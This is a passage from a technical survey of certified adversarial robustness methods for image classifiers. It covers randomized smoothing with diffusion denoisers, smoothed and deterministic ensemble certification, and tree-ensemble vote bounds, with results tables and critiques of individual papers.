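The first term measures how far individual predictions differ from the average, and the second, the entropy, measures how undecided the average is. The weights λ and η set how much each matters. Neither term involves the correct label, so the penalty can also be low for a network that is consistently wrong, and the ordinary classification loss has to prevent that. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is similar to SmoothAdv's, at 69% for radius 0.25 and 38% for radius 1.0, but the classifier used at radius 1.0 has only 52% clean accuracy.

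MACER, from Zhai and colleagues, needs no attack during training. It maximises the certified radius directly, which amounts to raising the share of noisy copies that get the correct label. On CIFAR-10, it certifies 71% of images at radius 0.25 with 81% clean accuracy, and 38% at radius 1.0 with 66% clean accuracy. It beats plain noise training at both radii without losing clean accuracy. It does less well on ImageNet at large radii, certifying 14% of images at radius 3.0, against 12% for plain noise training and 20% for SmoothAdv.

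These comparisons make the newer methods look somewhat better than they are, because each can use a different noise level at each radius. When Sun and colleagues fixed the noise level on CIFAR-10, plain noise training had higher clean accuracy than SmoothAdv, consistency training and two later methods, which overtook it only at larger radii. The newer methods gained on easy images and lost on hard ones. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly the two groups influence the network's weights, counting an image as easy if the network labels more than half of its noisy copies correctly. Under plain noise training, an easy image has 0.45 times the influence of a hard one. The ratio is 0.78 for consistency training, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS, a 2023 method with the highest average certified radius of the five.

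### Removing the noise first

Another approach is to put a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. The two together count as the base classifier, so the certificate still holds. Salman and colleagues introduced this method in 2020. They trained the denoiser either to reproduce the clean image or to preserve the classifier's prediction on it, and the second objective worked better. The method can certify a classifier that its user can query but not retrain. However, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 56% at radius 0.25 and 19% at radius 1.0, lower than with plain noise training.

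Carlini and colleagues replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise of many strengths. A diffusion model takes images of the form √α · x plus noise of variance 1 − α, where x is the clean image and α depends on the step. For smoothing, they found the step at which (1 − α)/α equals σ², multiplied the noisy image by √α, ran the model once to estimate the clean image, and passed the estimate to an ordinary classifier.

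Without retraining, this method certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 points above the best earlier result, with 83% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it certified 77% at radius 0.25 with 88% clean accuracy. At large radii, it did worse than the specialised methods, certifying 32% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 and 13% on ImageNet at radius 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when an image is very noisy, the diffusion model invents details that belong to another class.

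Their experiments also show why a diffusion model beats a dedicated denoiser. They trained several diffusion models on different ranges of noise and tested each on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.5. The classifier reached 60% accuracy with the model trained only on that noise level, 68% with the one trained on three levels, and 72% with the one trained on the full range.

The classifier had learned from a much larger image collection, which could explain part of the improvement. Extra data is not essential, though, because a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on denoised images reached a certified accuracy of 77% at radius 0.25 and 36% at radius 1.0. Fine-tuning the larger classifier raised its clean accuracy to 91% at σ = 0.25 and about 82% at σ = 0.5. These are about 7 and 16 points below the 97.9% it reached on clean images without smoothing.

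Running the denoiser repeatedly has mixed results. Each step of the usual procedure adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image. Compared with a single step, a procedure with no fresh noise raised one classifier's accuracy at σ = 1.0 from 36% to 54%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) compared one denoising attempt per copy with a majority vote over five. The vote raised certified accuracy on ImageNet and lowered clean accuracy. With two classes, a majority vote over five raises a 70% chance of the right label to 84% but lowers a 40% chance to 32%, so voting improves accuracy on easy images and reduces it on hard ones.

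### Recent methods

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model itself as the classifier. The model reconstructs the noisy image once for each possible class, and the class with the smallest error is the prediction. On CIFAR-10, this method certified 82% of images at radius 0.25, with 91% clean accuracy. Certifying each image takes about a billion runs of the network.

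Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, reduced the computation needed for certification by training one network to remove the noise and classify the image in a single run. They first train the network to give similar internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it with labels. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than that of Carlini and colleagues, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with 85 times less computation.

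Hedayatnia and colleagues keep the diffusion model and fine-tune the classifier to make it more robust. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the diffusion model's noise estimate, so the same error distorts the image more when σ is large. During fine-tuning, they adjust the random noise to maximize the classifier's loss on the denoised image, then train the classifier on that image. This resembles SmoothAdv, which adjusts the image instead of the noise. The improvement is largest at large radii. On ImageNet at radius 3.0, they certify 29% of images with 68% clean accuracy, compared with 20% and 40% for SmoothAdv.

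The table gives certified accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0 on both datasets, with the same classifier's clean accuracy in brackets. Results from before 2025 are included for historical context. A dash marks a figure that is missing or not comparable.

| Method | Status | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | History, 2019 | 43% (75%) | 22% (66%) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) |
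| SmoothAdv | History, 2019 | 58% (76%) | 38% (57%) | 56% (65%) | – |
| Consistency training | History, 2020 | 58% (76%) | 38% (52%) | 50% (55%) | 44% (55%) |
| MACER | History, 2020 | 59% (81%) | 38% (66%) | 57% (68%) | 43% (64%) |
| Purpose-built denoiser | History, 2020 | 41% (62%) | 19% (44%) | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) |
| Diffusion denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | History, 2022 | 63% (88%) | 32% (77%) | 71% (83%) | 54% (77%) |
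| The same with fine-tuning | History, 2022 | 66% (91%) | 36% (82%) | – | – |
| Diffusion classifier, Chen and colleagues | History, 2024 | 71% (91%) | 38% (77%) | – | – |
| Hardened classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues | Current, 2025 | 63% (75%) | 47% (75%) | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) |

On CIFAR-10, the 2024 diffusion classifier still leads at radius 0.5, with much higher clean accuracy, while the newest method, from Hedayatnia and colleagues, leads at radius 1.0. Their method also leads on ImageNet, but they tested only 100 images, so each ImageNet figure could be off by about nine points. On the same 100 images, the fine-tuned method of Carlini and colleagues certified 68% at radius 0.5 and 59% at radius 1.0, so the newest method's lead is six images at the smaller radius and five at the larger.

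Differences of a few points between papers mean little, even on larger test sets. Sun, Mao and Vechev (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025) reran the diffusion denoiser on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning and certified 57% of images at radius 0.5, where Carlini and colleagues had reported 63%. Part of the gap is probably because the rerun used 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000.

The table excludes some much higher figures, including the 2026 results of Lin and colleagues, for the reasons given earlier. It also excludes the 74% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 that their comparison lists for UCAN, a 2025 method with asymmetric noise. When the noise differs between pixels, the certified region is stretched in some directions, so UCAN's reported radius may not be comparable to a radius under uniform noise.

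Overall accuracy also doesn't show differences between classes, so a method could rank higher in this table even as its accuracy on the worst class falls. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) reports the worst class's certified accuracy alongside the overall figure and trains specifically to raise the worst-class figure.

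## Averaging several networks inside a smoothed classifier

The base classifier inside a smoothed classifier can itself be an ensemble. Every member scores each noisy copy of the input, and the label with the highest average score gets that copy's vote. CERTIFY then counts the votes as usual and needs no new proof. The next section covers the separate problem of certifying an ensemble without noise.

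### Why averaging steadies the vote

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, attribute the benefit of averaging to reduced variance. For a fixed input, they split the margin, a network's score for one label minus its score for another, into two parts. The clean part is the margin on the unaltered input. It varies between networks because each starts training from different random weights. The noise part is the change in the margin that the added noise causes. They assume the noise part has mean zero and is independent of the clean part.

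Suppose that one of these parts has variance s² in every network and correlation ζ between any two networks. In the average of k networks, its variance is

(1/k²)(ks² + k(k − 1)ζs²) = s² · (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k.

The formula holds for both parts, each with its own ζ, and the mean margin doesn't change. As k grows, the ratio (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k tends to ζ, so averaging removes only the variation that the networks don't share. With ζ = 0.5, averaging ten networks leaves 55% of the variance, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%.

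To see the effect on the certificate, suppose there are two classes, the margin is Gaussian under noise, and its mean is one standard deviation in favour of label A. A single network then gives A on 84% of noisy copies, for a radius of σ. Ten networks with ζ = 0.5 shrink the standard deviation by a factor of √0.55, or 0.74, so the same mean is now 1.35 standard deviations from zero. Label A gets 91% of the copies and the radius grows to 1.35σ. Other cases follow from the same formula:

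| Networks | Radius with ζ = 0.2 | with ζ = 0.5 | with ζ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 3 | 1.46σ | 1.22σ | 1.04σ |
| 10 | 1.89σ | 1.35σ | 1.05σ |
| 50 | 2.15σ | 1.40σ | 1.05σ |
| No limit | 2.24σ | 1.41σ | 1.05σ |

Three networks with a correlation of 0.2 do better than any number with a correlation of 0.5.

After training, the clean part is fixed, so only the noise part affects the certificate. Averaging the clean part over several networks makes the result depend less on the randomness of a single training run.

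Averaging networks increases the certified radius of the label favoured by their mean margin, whether or not that label is correct. If the mean margin is half a standard deviation in favour of the wrong label, averaging ten networks cuts the correct label's share from 31% to 25% and increases the wrong label's certified radius from 0.50σ to 0.67σ.

The size of the gain depends on the Gaussian assumption. Horváth and colleagues also derive a bound that holds for any distribution. For two classes, it states that p_A is at least 1 minus the ratio of the variance to the squared mean margin. In the example above, this bound rises only from 0 to 0.45, which is too low to certify anything. They therefore tested the Gaussian assumption on 50 small networks, using 100 CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 noisy copies of each. It fitted very well at σ = 0.25. At σ = 1.0, the noise also shifted many scores in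 a consistent direction, and averaging can't remove a shift that all the networks share.

### What the ensembles gained

Horváth and colleagues then trained networks that differed only in their random seed. The exceptions were the SmoothAdv networks on ImageNet, which came from earlier work and had been trained against attacks of different strengths. The table compares the best single member with the ensemble, using ten networks at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and three networks at σ = 1.0 on ImageNet. Clean accuracy counts abstentions as failures.

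| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise training | 65.8% → 69.0% | 42.2% → 49.8% | 22.0% → 29.8% | 10.8% → 15.0% | +21% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 63.2% → 65.0% | 48.8% → 49.4% | 36.0% → 38.6% | 22.4% → 26.2% | +7% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 52.6% → 52.4% | 46.0% → 45.8% | 37.2% → 38.8% | 28.0% → 30.4% | +3% |
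| ImageNet, noise training | 42.4% → 43.8% | 37.2% → 38.4% | 31.4% → 34.4% | 25.8% → 29.8% | +13% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 43.2% → 44.6% | 39.8% → 40.2% | 35.0% → 37.2% | 29.4% → 34.0% | +8% |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 40.6% → 38.6% | 38.6% → 36.0% | 33.8% → 34.0% | 29.8% → 30.0% | +5% |

The paper's headline claim is that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks raise the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best member, but its full results include smaller gains, such as 3% for SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and 1% at σ = 1.0. Specialised training methods like SmoothAdv already make a single network's predictions more consistent under noise, which probably leaves less variance for averaging to remove.

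In most rows, clean and certified accuracy rise together, which is unusual in this field. The main exception is SmoothAdv on ImageNet, where one of the three members had only 32% clean accuracy and lowered the ensemble's accuracy.

The gains are largest for plain noise training at σ = 0.25, where averaging ten networks raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.6% to 83.4% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45.6% to 55.4%. A single SmoothAdv network at the same noise level had 70.4% clean accuracy and 54.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The ten plain networks took about 17 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 103 hours for the SmoothAdv network. The SmoothAdv network had higher certified accuracy at radius 0.75, at 48% compared with 42%.

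The gain from ensembling is much larger than the variation between random seeds. Across ten ensembles of five small networks, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 averaged 51.0% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, against 43.7% for single networks. Most of the gain comes from the first few members. With small networks at σ = 0.25, five members gave about 80% of the gain in average radius that 50 gave, and three members, with less than half as many parameters in total, beat a single large network.

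Averaging also helped when only the denoiser differed. With four denoisers in front of one ordinary classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 36.8% to 45.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

### More networks or more noise samples

Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took 4.1 hours with one large network and 41 hours with ten. The same computing time could instead pay for ten times as many noisy copies with one network. Horváth and colleagues compared the two options for plain noise training at σ = 0.5:

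| Networks and noisy copies | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.75 | at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network, 100,000 copies | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 6.6% | 0% |
| 1 network, 1,000,000 copies | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.4% | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| 10 networks, 100,000 copies | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 0% |

Extra networks can raise the true p_A, while extra copies only bring the lower bound closer to it. If p_A is 0.841, 100,000 copies certify a radius of about 0.985σ, and unlimited copies would certify only σ. The exception is radius 2.0, which is larger than any radius 100,000 copies can certify.

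With consistency training, the average certified radius hides this difference because it is nearly the same for one network with a million copies (0.752) and for the ensemble (0.756). The ensemble certifies more images at radius 0.25 (59.0% against 54.8%), but the single network's average is raised by its results at radius 2.0, where it certifies 14.6% of images and the ensemble certifies none.

Two techniques reduce the computation an ensemble needs. The first, adaptive sampling, tests one radius chosen in advance and draws noisy copies of the image in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. After each stage, the procedure certifies the image if the lower bound on p_A is high enough for that radius, abstains if an upper bound shows that more copies are unlikely to help, and otherwise draws a fresh, larger set. For a target radius of σ, for example, p_A must be at least 0.841. If the first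 100 copies all agree, the lower bound is 0.92, so the procedure can stop. Any of the four stages could produce a false certificate, so each may use only a quarter of the allowed error probability. The last stage therefore needs about 20% more copies than the usual 100,000 to reach the same maximum radius.

The second technique evaluates only part of the ensemble on easy copies. It runs the members in order of their accuracy on held-out noisy images, and if the first K agree on a label, it averages those K and skips the rest. The certificate still holds because this rule defines a slightly different base classifier. For ten consistency-trained networks at σ = 0.25, K = 5 kept the whole gain in average certified radius and made certification 1.6 times faster. K = 2 kept 81% of the gain and made certification 3.3 times faster.

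Together, the two techniques made certifying these ten networks 67 times faster at radius 0.25 and 10 times faster at radius 0.75, with no loss of certified accuracy. The ensemble then takes no longer to certify than one network under the standard procedure. But adaptive sampling also speeds up certification of a single network, by factors of 35 and 5 at the same two radii, so an ensemble still takes about five times as long to certify as a single network when both use the fastest method available.

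### Diverse gradients and large margins

The variance formula shows that less correlated members help, but not how to train them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, derive conditions that suggest a training method. They use the gradient of the margin, which gives the direction in which a small alteration raises the margin fastest and how fast it rises. Let m be the average margin of the members between the correct label and a rival, and let g be the average of their gradients. If the gradients were constant, an alteration of size r could lower the margin by at most r‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. Real gradients change from place to place, so the argument also needs a limit β on how fast each class score's gradient can change. The ensemble is certainly robust within radius r if, for every rival label,

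‖g‖ ≤ m/r − βr,

and it can be robust only if

‖g‖ ≤ m/r + βr.

Both conditions are easier to meet when the average margin is large and the average gradient is short. The average gradient is shorter if the members' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. For example, with two members whose gradients have length 1, an average margin of 0.6 and β = 0, the guaranteed radius is 0.6 if the gradients are parallel, 0.85 if they are at right angles and 1.2 if they are 120 degrees apart.

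Yang and colleagues overstate their result when they describe diverse gradients and large margins as sufficient and necessary for a robust ensemble. The two inequalities coincide only when β is zero, and the average gradient can also be small because each member's gradient is small, even if the gradients are not diverse.

The theorem is also of little use for certification. They prove that smoothing keeps β below 2/σ². With β set to that bound and confidence scores between 0 and 1, the sufficient condition can't hold for any radius above 0.71σ, while ordinary sampling with 100,000 copies can certify up to 3.8σ. They therefore use the theorem only to design the training, and they certify the finished ensemble by sampling.

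Their method, diversity-regularised training, adds two penalties to the usual loss. For each pair of members that both label a noisy training image correctly, the first penalty is the length of the sum of their margin gradients. The second grows as the members' margins over their runner-up labels shrink. The table gives certified accuracy for one network, for a plain average of three, and for three networks with the penalties, in that order:

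| Data and base training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise training | 79 / 81 / 82% | 47 / 54 / 58% | 23 / 29 / 34% | 7 / 9 / 16% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 69 / 72 / 73% | 54 / 58 / 60% | 35 / 36 / 40% | 16 / 16 / 20% |
| ImageNet, noise training | 57 / 58 / 52% | 46 / 47 / 47% | 37 / 39 / 42% | 20 / 22 / 24% |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 55 / 55 / 50% | 49 / 50 / 47% | 44 / 44 / 44% | 27 / 28 / 30% |

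On CIFAR-10, the penalties improve certified accuracy at every radius, especially at large ones. On ImageNet, they lower clean accuracy by five or six points and improve certified accuracy only at radii of about 1.0 and above. As in the earlier comparison of training methods, each figure comes from the best noise level for that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row.

Yang and colleagues call the benefit of plain averaging marginal and Horváth and colleagues call it substantial, but their results differ less than these descriptions suggest. In the table above, plain averaging adds six points at radii 0.5 and 1.0 for noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10, close to what Horváth and colleagues found with ten networks. It adds two points or less on ImageNet. Ensembles are no longer the strongest option at small radii. The best CIFAR-10 ensembles here certify about 60%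 at radius 0.5, while the diffusion denoiser of 2022 certified 63% with 88% clean accuracy.

### Mixing members from different training methods

Another way to lower the correlation is to combine networks from different training methods. Horváth and colleagues tried this briefly and found smaller gains than from networks of one kind, because weaker members pulled down stronger ones. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, disagree. Their method, EsbRS, extends the variance argument to members with different variances and unequal weights. For two members with variances V₁ and V₂, covariance C and weights w and 1 − w, the variance of the combined margin is

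w²V₁ + 2w(1 − w)C + (1 − w)²V₂.

If V₁ = 1, V₂ = 2 and C = 0.5, equal weights give a variance of 1.0, no better than the first member alone. The best weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which give 0.875.

Averaging can do harm when one network is much noisier than the others. With equal weights, two networks do worse than the first alone whenever V₂ + 2C > 3V₁, where V₁ and V₂ are their variances and C is their covariance. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that averaging can do harm when different networks covary more than each one varies by itself, but that can't happen, because a covariance never exceeds the larger of the two variances.

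Their experiments on CIFAR-10 mix networks from SmoothAdv, MACER and their own method, AdvMacer, which maximises the certified radius on adversarially altered training images. Each cell gives the average certified radius, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Members | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AdvMacer | 0.554 (76.0%) | 0.742 (58.4%) | 0.794 (47.6%) |
| 3 AdvMacer | 0.583 (76.4%) | 0.772 (58.8%) | 0.805 (47.6%) |
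| 1 AdvMacer, 2 SmoothAdv | 0.572 (77.2%) | 0.783 (59.4%) | 0.810 (47.2%) |
| 1 AdvMacer, 2 MACER | 0.570 (80.4%) | 0.723 (65.0%) | 0.760 (44.0%) |

Mixing in SmoothAdv networks beats using three AdvMacer networks at two of the three noise levels, but only by about 1%. At σ = 0.5, the mixture with MACER has a lower average radius than a single AdvMacer network, but its clean accuracy is nearly seven points higher. A defender who mainly cares about unaltered inputs and small alterations might prefer this mixture.

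Liu and colleagues also calculate weights for each input, estimating the variances from noisy copies of the input and from slightly perturbed versions of the two networks. These weights gave an average radius of 0.576 and clean accuracy of 76.6%, compared with 0.572 and 76.0% for equal weights. The difference in accuracy is three images out of 500. Their printed formula for the best weights has the sign of the covariance reversed, so it gives the wrong weights unless the two variances are equal.

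Weights that depend on the input also weaken the guarantee. Certification took only about 1.5 times as long as with equal weights, so the procedure can't have recalculated the weights for each of the 100,000 noisy copies. The certificate therefore applies to an ensemble whose weights are fixed at their values for the original input. An attacker's altered input would produce different weights, and the standard theorem doesn't cover that change.

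### A majority vote over random weights

In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) study an ensemble with unlimited members. They add Gaussian noise to both a network's weights and its input, and take the majority label over both kinds of noise. Each draw of the weight noise amounts to a new member.

Their result is a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how much worse a randomised classifier can do on new data than on its training data. For a network with n layers and m training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data:

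error under attack ≤ training error + O(√((Φ + ln(nm/δ))/(m − 1))).

The training error here also counts correct answers whose margin is too small, and Φ depends on the size of the weights. The attack on each input must stay within an L2 radius whose square is

−2Ψ ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²).

Here p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels, and Ψ shrinks as the layers' spectral norms grow. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. Smaller spectral norms generally improve both the error bound and the radius, so reducing them may raise accuracy and robustness together.

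The bound is limited because each input has its own radius, which is zero where the vote is tied. An attack within that radius can't change the label, so the error under attack equals the clean error. The theorem therefore gives no certified accuracy at a fixed radius, and it can't show that robustness can be gained without losing accuracy.

In their experiments, Jin and colleagues calculate each radius with the same formula but use the noise variance σ² in place of Ψ. This is cautious, since with vote shares of 0.841 and 0.159 it gives a radius of 0.79σ, while the standard smoothing formula, which also holds for base classifiers with random weights, gives σ.

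They also train with a penalty that lowers the spectral norms. This adds 2% to 3% to training time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report that the penalty modestly increases the certified radius while maintaining accuracy, but they caution that their figures aren't comparable with those for standard smoothed classifiers.

### Certified and empirical robustness in CEAR

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines a certified ensemble with measures that make attacks harder to compute. Each ensemble has five networks, each trained with its own noise level, drawn from 0.5 to 1.5 times a base value. The networks learn by distillation, using another network's softened class probabilities instead of plain labels. To classify an input, CEAR adds noise to it and combines the members' probabilities using either a weighted average that favours members with higher certified accuracy or the geometric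 median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the members' outputs, so a single extreme member can't shift it far.

CEAR uses the standard smoothing certificate with the ensemble as the base classifier. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the weighted version has 47% clean accuracy and certifies 30% of images at radius 0.5 and 20% at radius 1.0. The corresponding figures are 42%, 23% and 11% for a single noise-trained network, and 43%, 26% and 16% for SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble.

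At σ = 0.25, varying the training noise across members lowered the weighted ensemble's clean accuracy from 79% to 76% and raised its certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 31% to 36%.

Distillation and the varied training noise can affect the certificate only by changing how often the ensemble gives the same label under noise. CEAR also uses distillation, and the noise it adds when classifying, to hide the gradients that many attacks follow. Sadig and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with gradient attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.03. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR, 60% against SWEEN and 97% against a single smoothed network.

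The comparison favours the ensembles because the attacks on the single network targeted that network directly, while those on the ensembles targeted one member at a time and had to carry over to the others. An attacker could instead target the ensemble's combined output and average the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Sadig and colleagues themselves warn that defences that hide gradients can create a false sense of security.

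Much of this resistance appears to be unproven. A change of 0.03 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 1.66. CEAR withstood 54% of the attacks at this limit, but the weighted version at σ = 1.0 certifies only 15% of images at radius 1.5 and 10% at radius 1.75.

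## Certifying an ensemble from its members' margins and votes

Researchers can also certify an ensemble deterministically, without adding noise. They either bound how far an attacker can lower the members' margins or count how many of the members' votes an attacker can change.

### Bounding the average margin

For a small network, a program can calculate a linear function that stays below the margin between the correct label and a rival everywhere within the attacker's limit. If the attacker changes the input by δ, the margin is then at least c + L·δ, where c is a number and L lists the bound's sensitivity to each feature. An L-infinity attacker with limit ε does most damage by moving every feature by ε in the harmful direction, so the margin is at least

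c − ε‖L‖₁,

where ‖L‖₁ is the L1 norm of L. If this bound is positive for every rival label, the network has a certificate for that input.

Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, extend the bound to a weighted average of networks. Their algorithm, RobBoost, gives network t a weight a_t, with no negative weights and a total of 1. The ensemble's margin is at least

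M = Σ a_t c_t − ε‖Σ a_t L_t‖₁.

An ensemble's bound can be positive even when every member's own bound is negative, because the entries of the members' L lists can cancel when averaged. Suppose ε = 0.1 and two networks both have c = 1, one with L = (6, 6) and the other with L = (6, −6). Each network's bound is 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.2, so neither has a certificate. The average of the two lists is (6, 0), so the equally weighted ensemble has a bound of 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.4.

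### Choosing the weights

Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten doesn't change its predictions, but it makes its margin ten times as large. RobBoost therefore starts by dividing each network's scores by the average of its c over all training images and rival labels. It then looks for the weights that minimise

Σ_k Σ_j max(1 − M(x_k, j), 0),

where the sum covers every training image x_k and every rival label j. Each term is zero if the bound is at least 1 and grows steadily as the bound falls below that. The sum is a substitute for the number of uncertified cases, which changes in jumps and is hard to minimise directly.

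RobBoost uses coordinate descent, adjusting one weight at a time and rescaling the others so that the total stays at 1. The objective is piecewise linear as that weight varies, so its minimum lies at a breakpoint or at an end of the range. The algorithm sorts the breakpoints and checks each one. Two or three passes through the weights were enough in the experiments.

To save time, Zhang and colleagues first discard training images on which every network has a positive bound, since any choice of weights keeps those certified. They also discard images on which every network has a negative bound, up to 14% of the total, because they assume no ensemble can help there. The two-network example shows that an ensemble sometimes can. The error affects only the choice of weights, so the final certificates are still valid, but RobBoost may miss some of the benefit of cancellation.

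They tested the method with 12 networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 11 on CIFAR-10. The networks had different architectures, and all came from a training method designed to raise certified margins. Pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Data and L-infinity limit | Clean accuracy, equal weights | Clean accuracy, RobBoost | Certified accuracy, equal weights | Certified accuracy, RobBoost |
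|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 97.7% | 98.1% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.7% | 90.2% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 61.7% | 65.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.1% | 39.1% | 25.5% | 25.7% |

Choosing the weights, including giving some networks zero weight, adds at most about two percentage points of certified accuracy. The clean accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, so they probably come from only 256 test images. If so, RobBoost's lead on MNIST at 0.3 is four images.

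Combining networks matters more than weighting them. On MNIST at 0.3, even an equally weighted ensemble had higher clean and certified accuracy than the best single network from earlier work with the same training method, which had 85.1% clean and 56.9% certified accuracy.

### When equal weights fail

Equal weights do badly when some members are much more fragile than others. With ε = 0.1 again, a robust network with c = 1 and L = (2, 2) has a bound of 0.6, and a fragile one with c = 1 and L = (20, 20) has a bound of −3. Equal weights give the ensemble a bound of −1.2, so adding the fragile network removes the certificate. Weights of 0.9 on the robust network and 0.1 on the fragile one give 0.24, which keeps it.

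Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in a second experiment, where they trained five networks with one architecture, each on a random 80% of the pixels. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the members' certified accuracy ranged from 48.4% to 57.0%. The equally weighted ensemble reached 56.1%, worse than the best member alone, and RobBoost reached 57.2%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the members were within half a percentage point of each other, and both ensembles reached 46.4%.

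They also trained five networks in sequence, each to improve the bound of the ensemble so far. On MNIST at 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 60.2% with one network to 65.4% with five, two points better than weighting existing networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached 50.5%, which is no better than weighting existing networks.

### When a majority of members have certificates

Hard voting allows a simpler rule. If more than half of the members are certified for the same label on an input, the ensemble's vote is certified for that label too, because those members form a majority however the others vote.

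Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, found this rule almost useless for an ensemble of five MNIST networks. They had trained each network to be robust on only two of the ten digits, so three networks rarely had certificates for the same image. Averaging the networks' scores and treating the average as one large network worked much better. The averaged ensemble certified 85.3% of images at an L-infinity limit of 0.1 and had 98.3% clean accuracy, compared with 72.7% and 95.0% for a single network trained to be robust on all digits. The single network was a weak baseline, though, since the ensembles of Zhang and colleagues certified about 95% at the same limit.

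Jonas and Evans also tried rejecting any input on which the members disagree. With ten networks, the ensemble mislabeled only 0.1% of clean images but rejected 9.7%. They report that 85.4% of images are certifiably robust under this rule, counting an image as robust if at least one member has a certificate for it. This guarantees only that no alteration makes all ten networks agree on a wrong label. An attacker may still be able to force a rejection, so the figure isn't comparable with certified accuracies that count abstentions as failures.

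### Attacks that cannot be combined

The majority rule doesn't work in reverse, because an ensemble's vote can be stable even if none of its members is. Suppose a traffic detector consists of three trees, the input has a packet count of 10, and the attacker can change the count by up to 3. Tree 1 answers "malicious" if the count is at most 12, tree 2 if it is at least 8, and tree 3 unless it is exactly 11. The attacker can change any one tree's answer, but no count from 7 to 13 changes two at once, so the majority vote stays "malicious".

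| Packet count | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | malicious | harmless | malicious | malicious |
| 8 to 10 | malicious | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| 11 | malicious | malicious | harmless | malicious |
| 12 | malicious | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| 13 | harmless | malicious | malicious | malicious |

The attacker can fool any one of the trees, but fooling each tree takes a different packet count, and the input can have only one count. Exact certification therefore requires checking whether a single alteration can fool enough members at once to change the ensemble's prediction. This check is slow for large forests in general, but it is fast when the thresholds lie far enough apart, as a later section explains.

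In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) use a quicker bound for attackers who can change up to b features by any amount. For each feature, they separately count the correct trees that an increase might fool and those that a decrease might fool, since the attacker can pick only one direction per feature. If the trees at risk under the worst choice of features and directions, plus those already wrong, make up less than half of the forest, the forest's vote stays correct.

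On a breast cancer dataset with two altered features, this bound certified 88% of cases for one forest, and an exhaustive search showed the true figure was 90%. For another forest, the bound certified no cases, and the true figure was 67%. The bound also fails on the three trees above because it counts trees 1 and 3 as both at risk from an increase, although no single increase makes both misclassify.

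### Separate training data for each member

Vote counting becomes much easier if each change the attacker makes can reach only one member. Deep Partition Aggregation, from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, arranges this for poisoning attacks, in which the attacker alters the training data. It has three steps:

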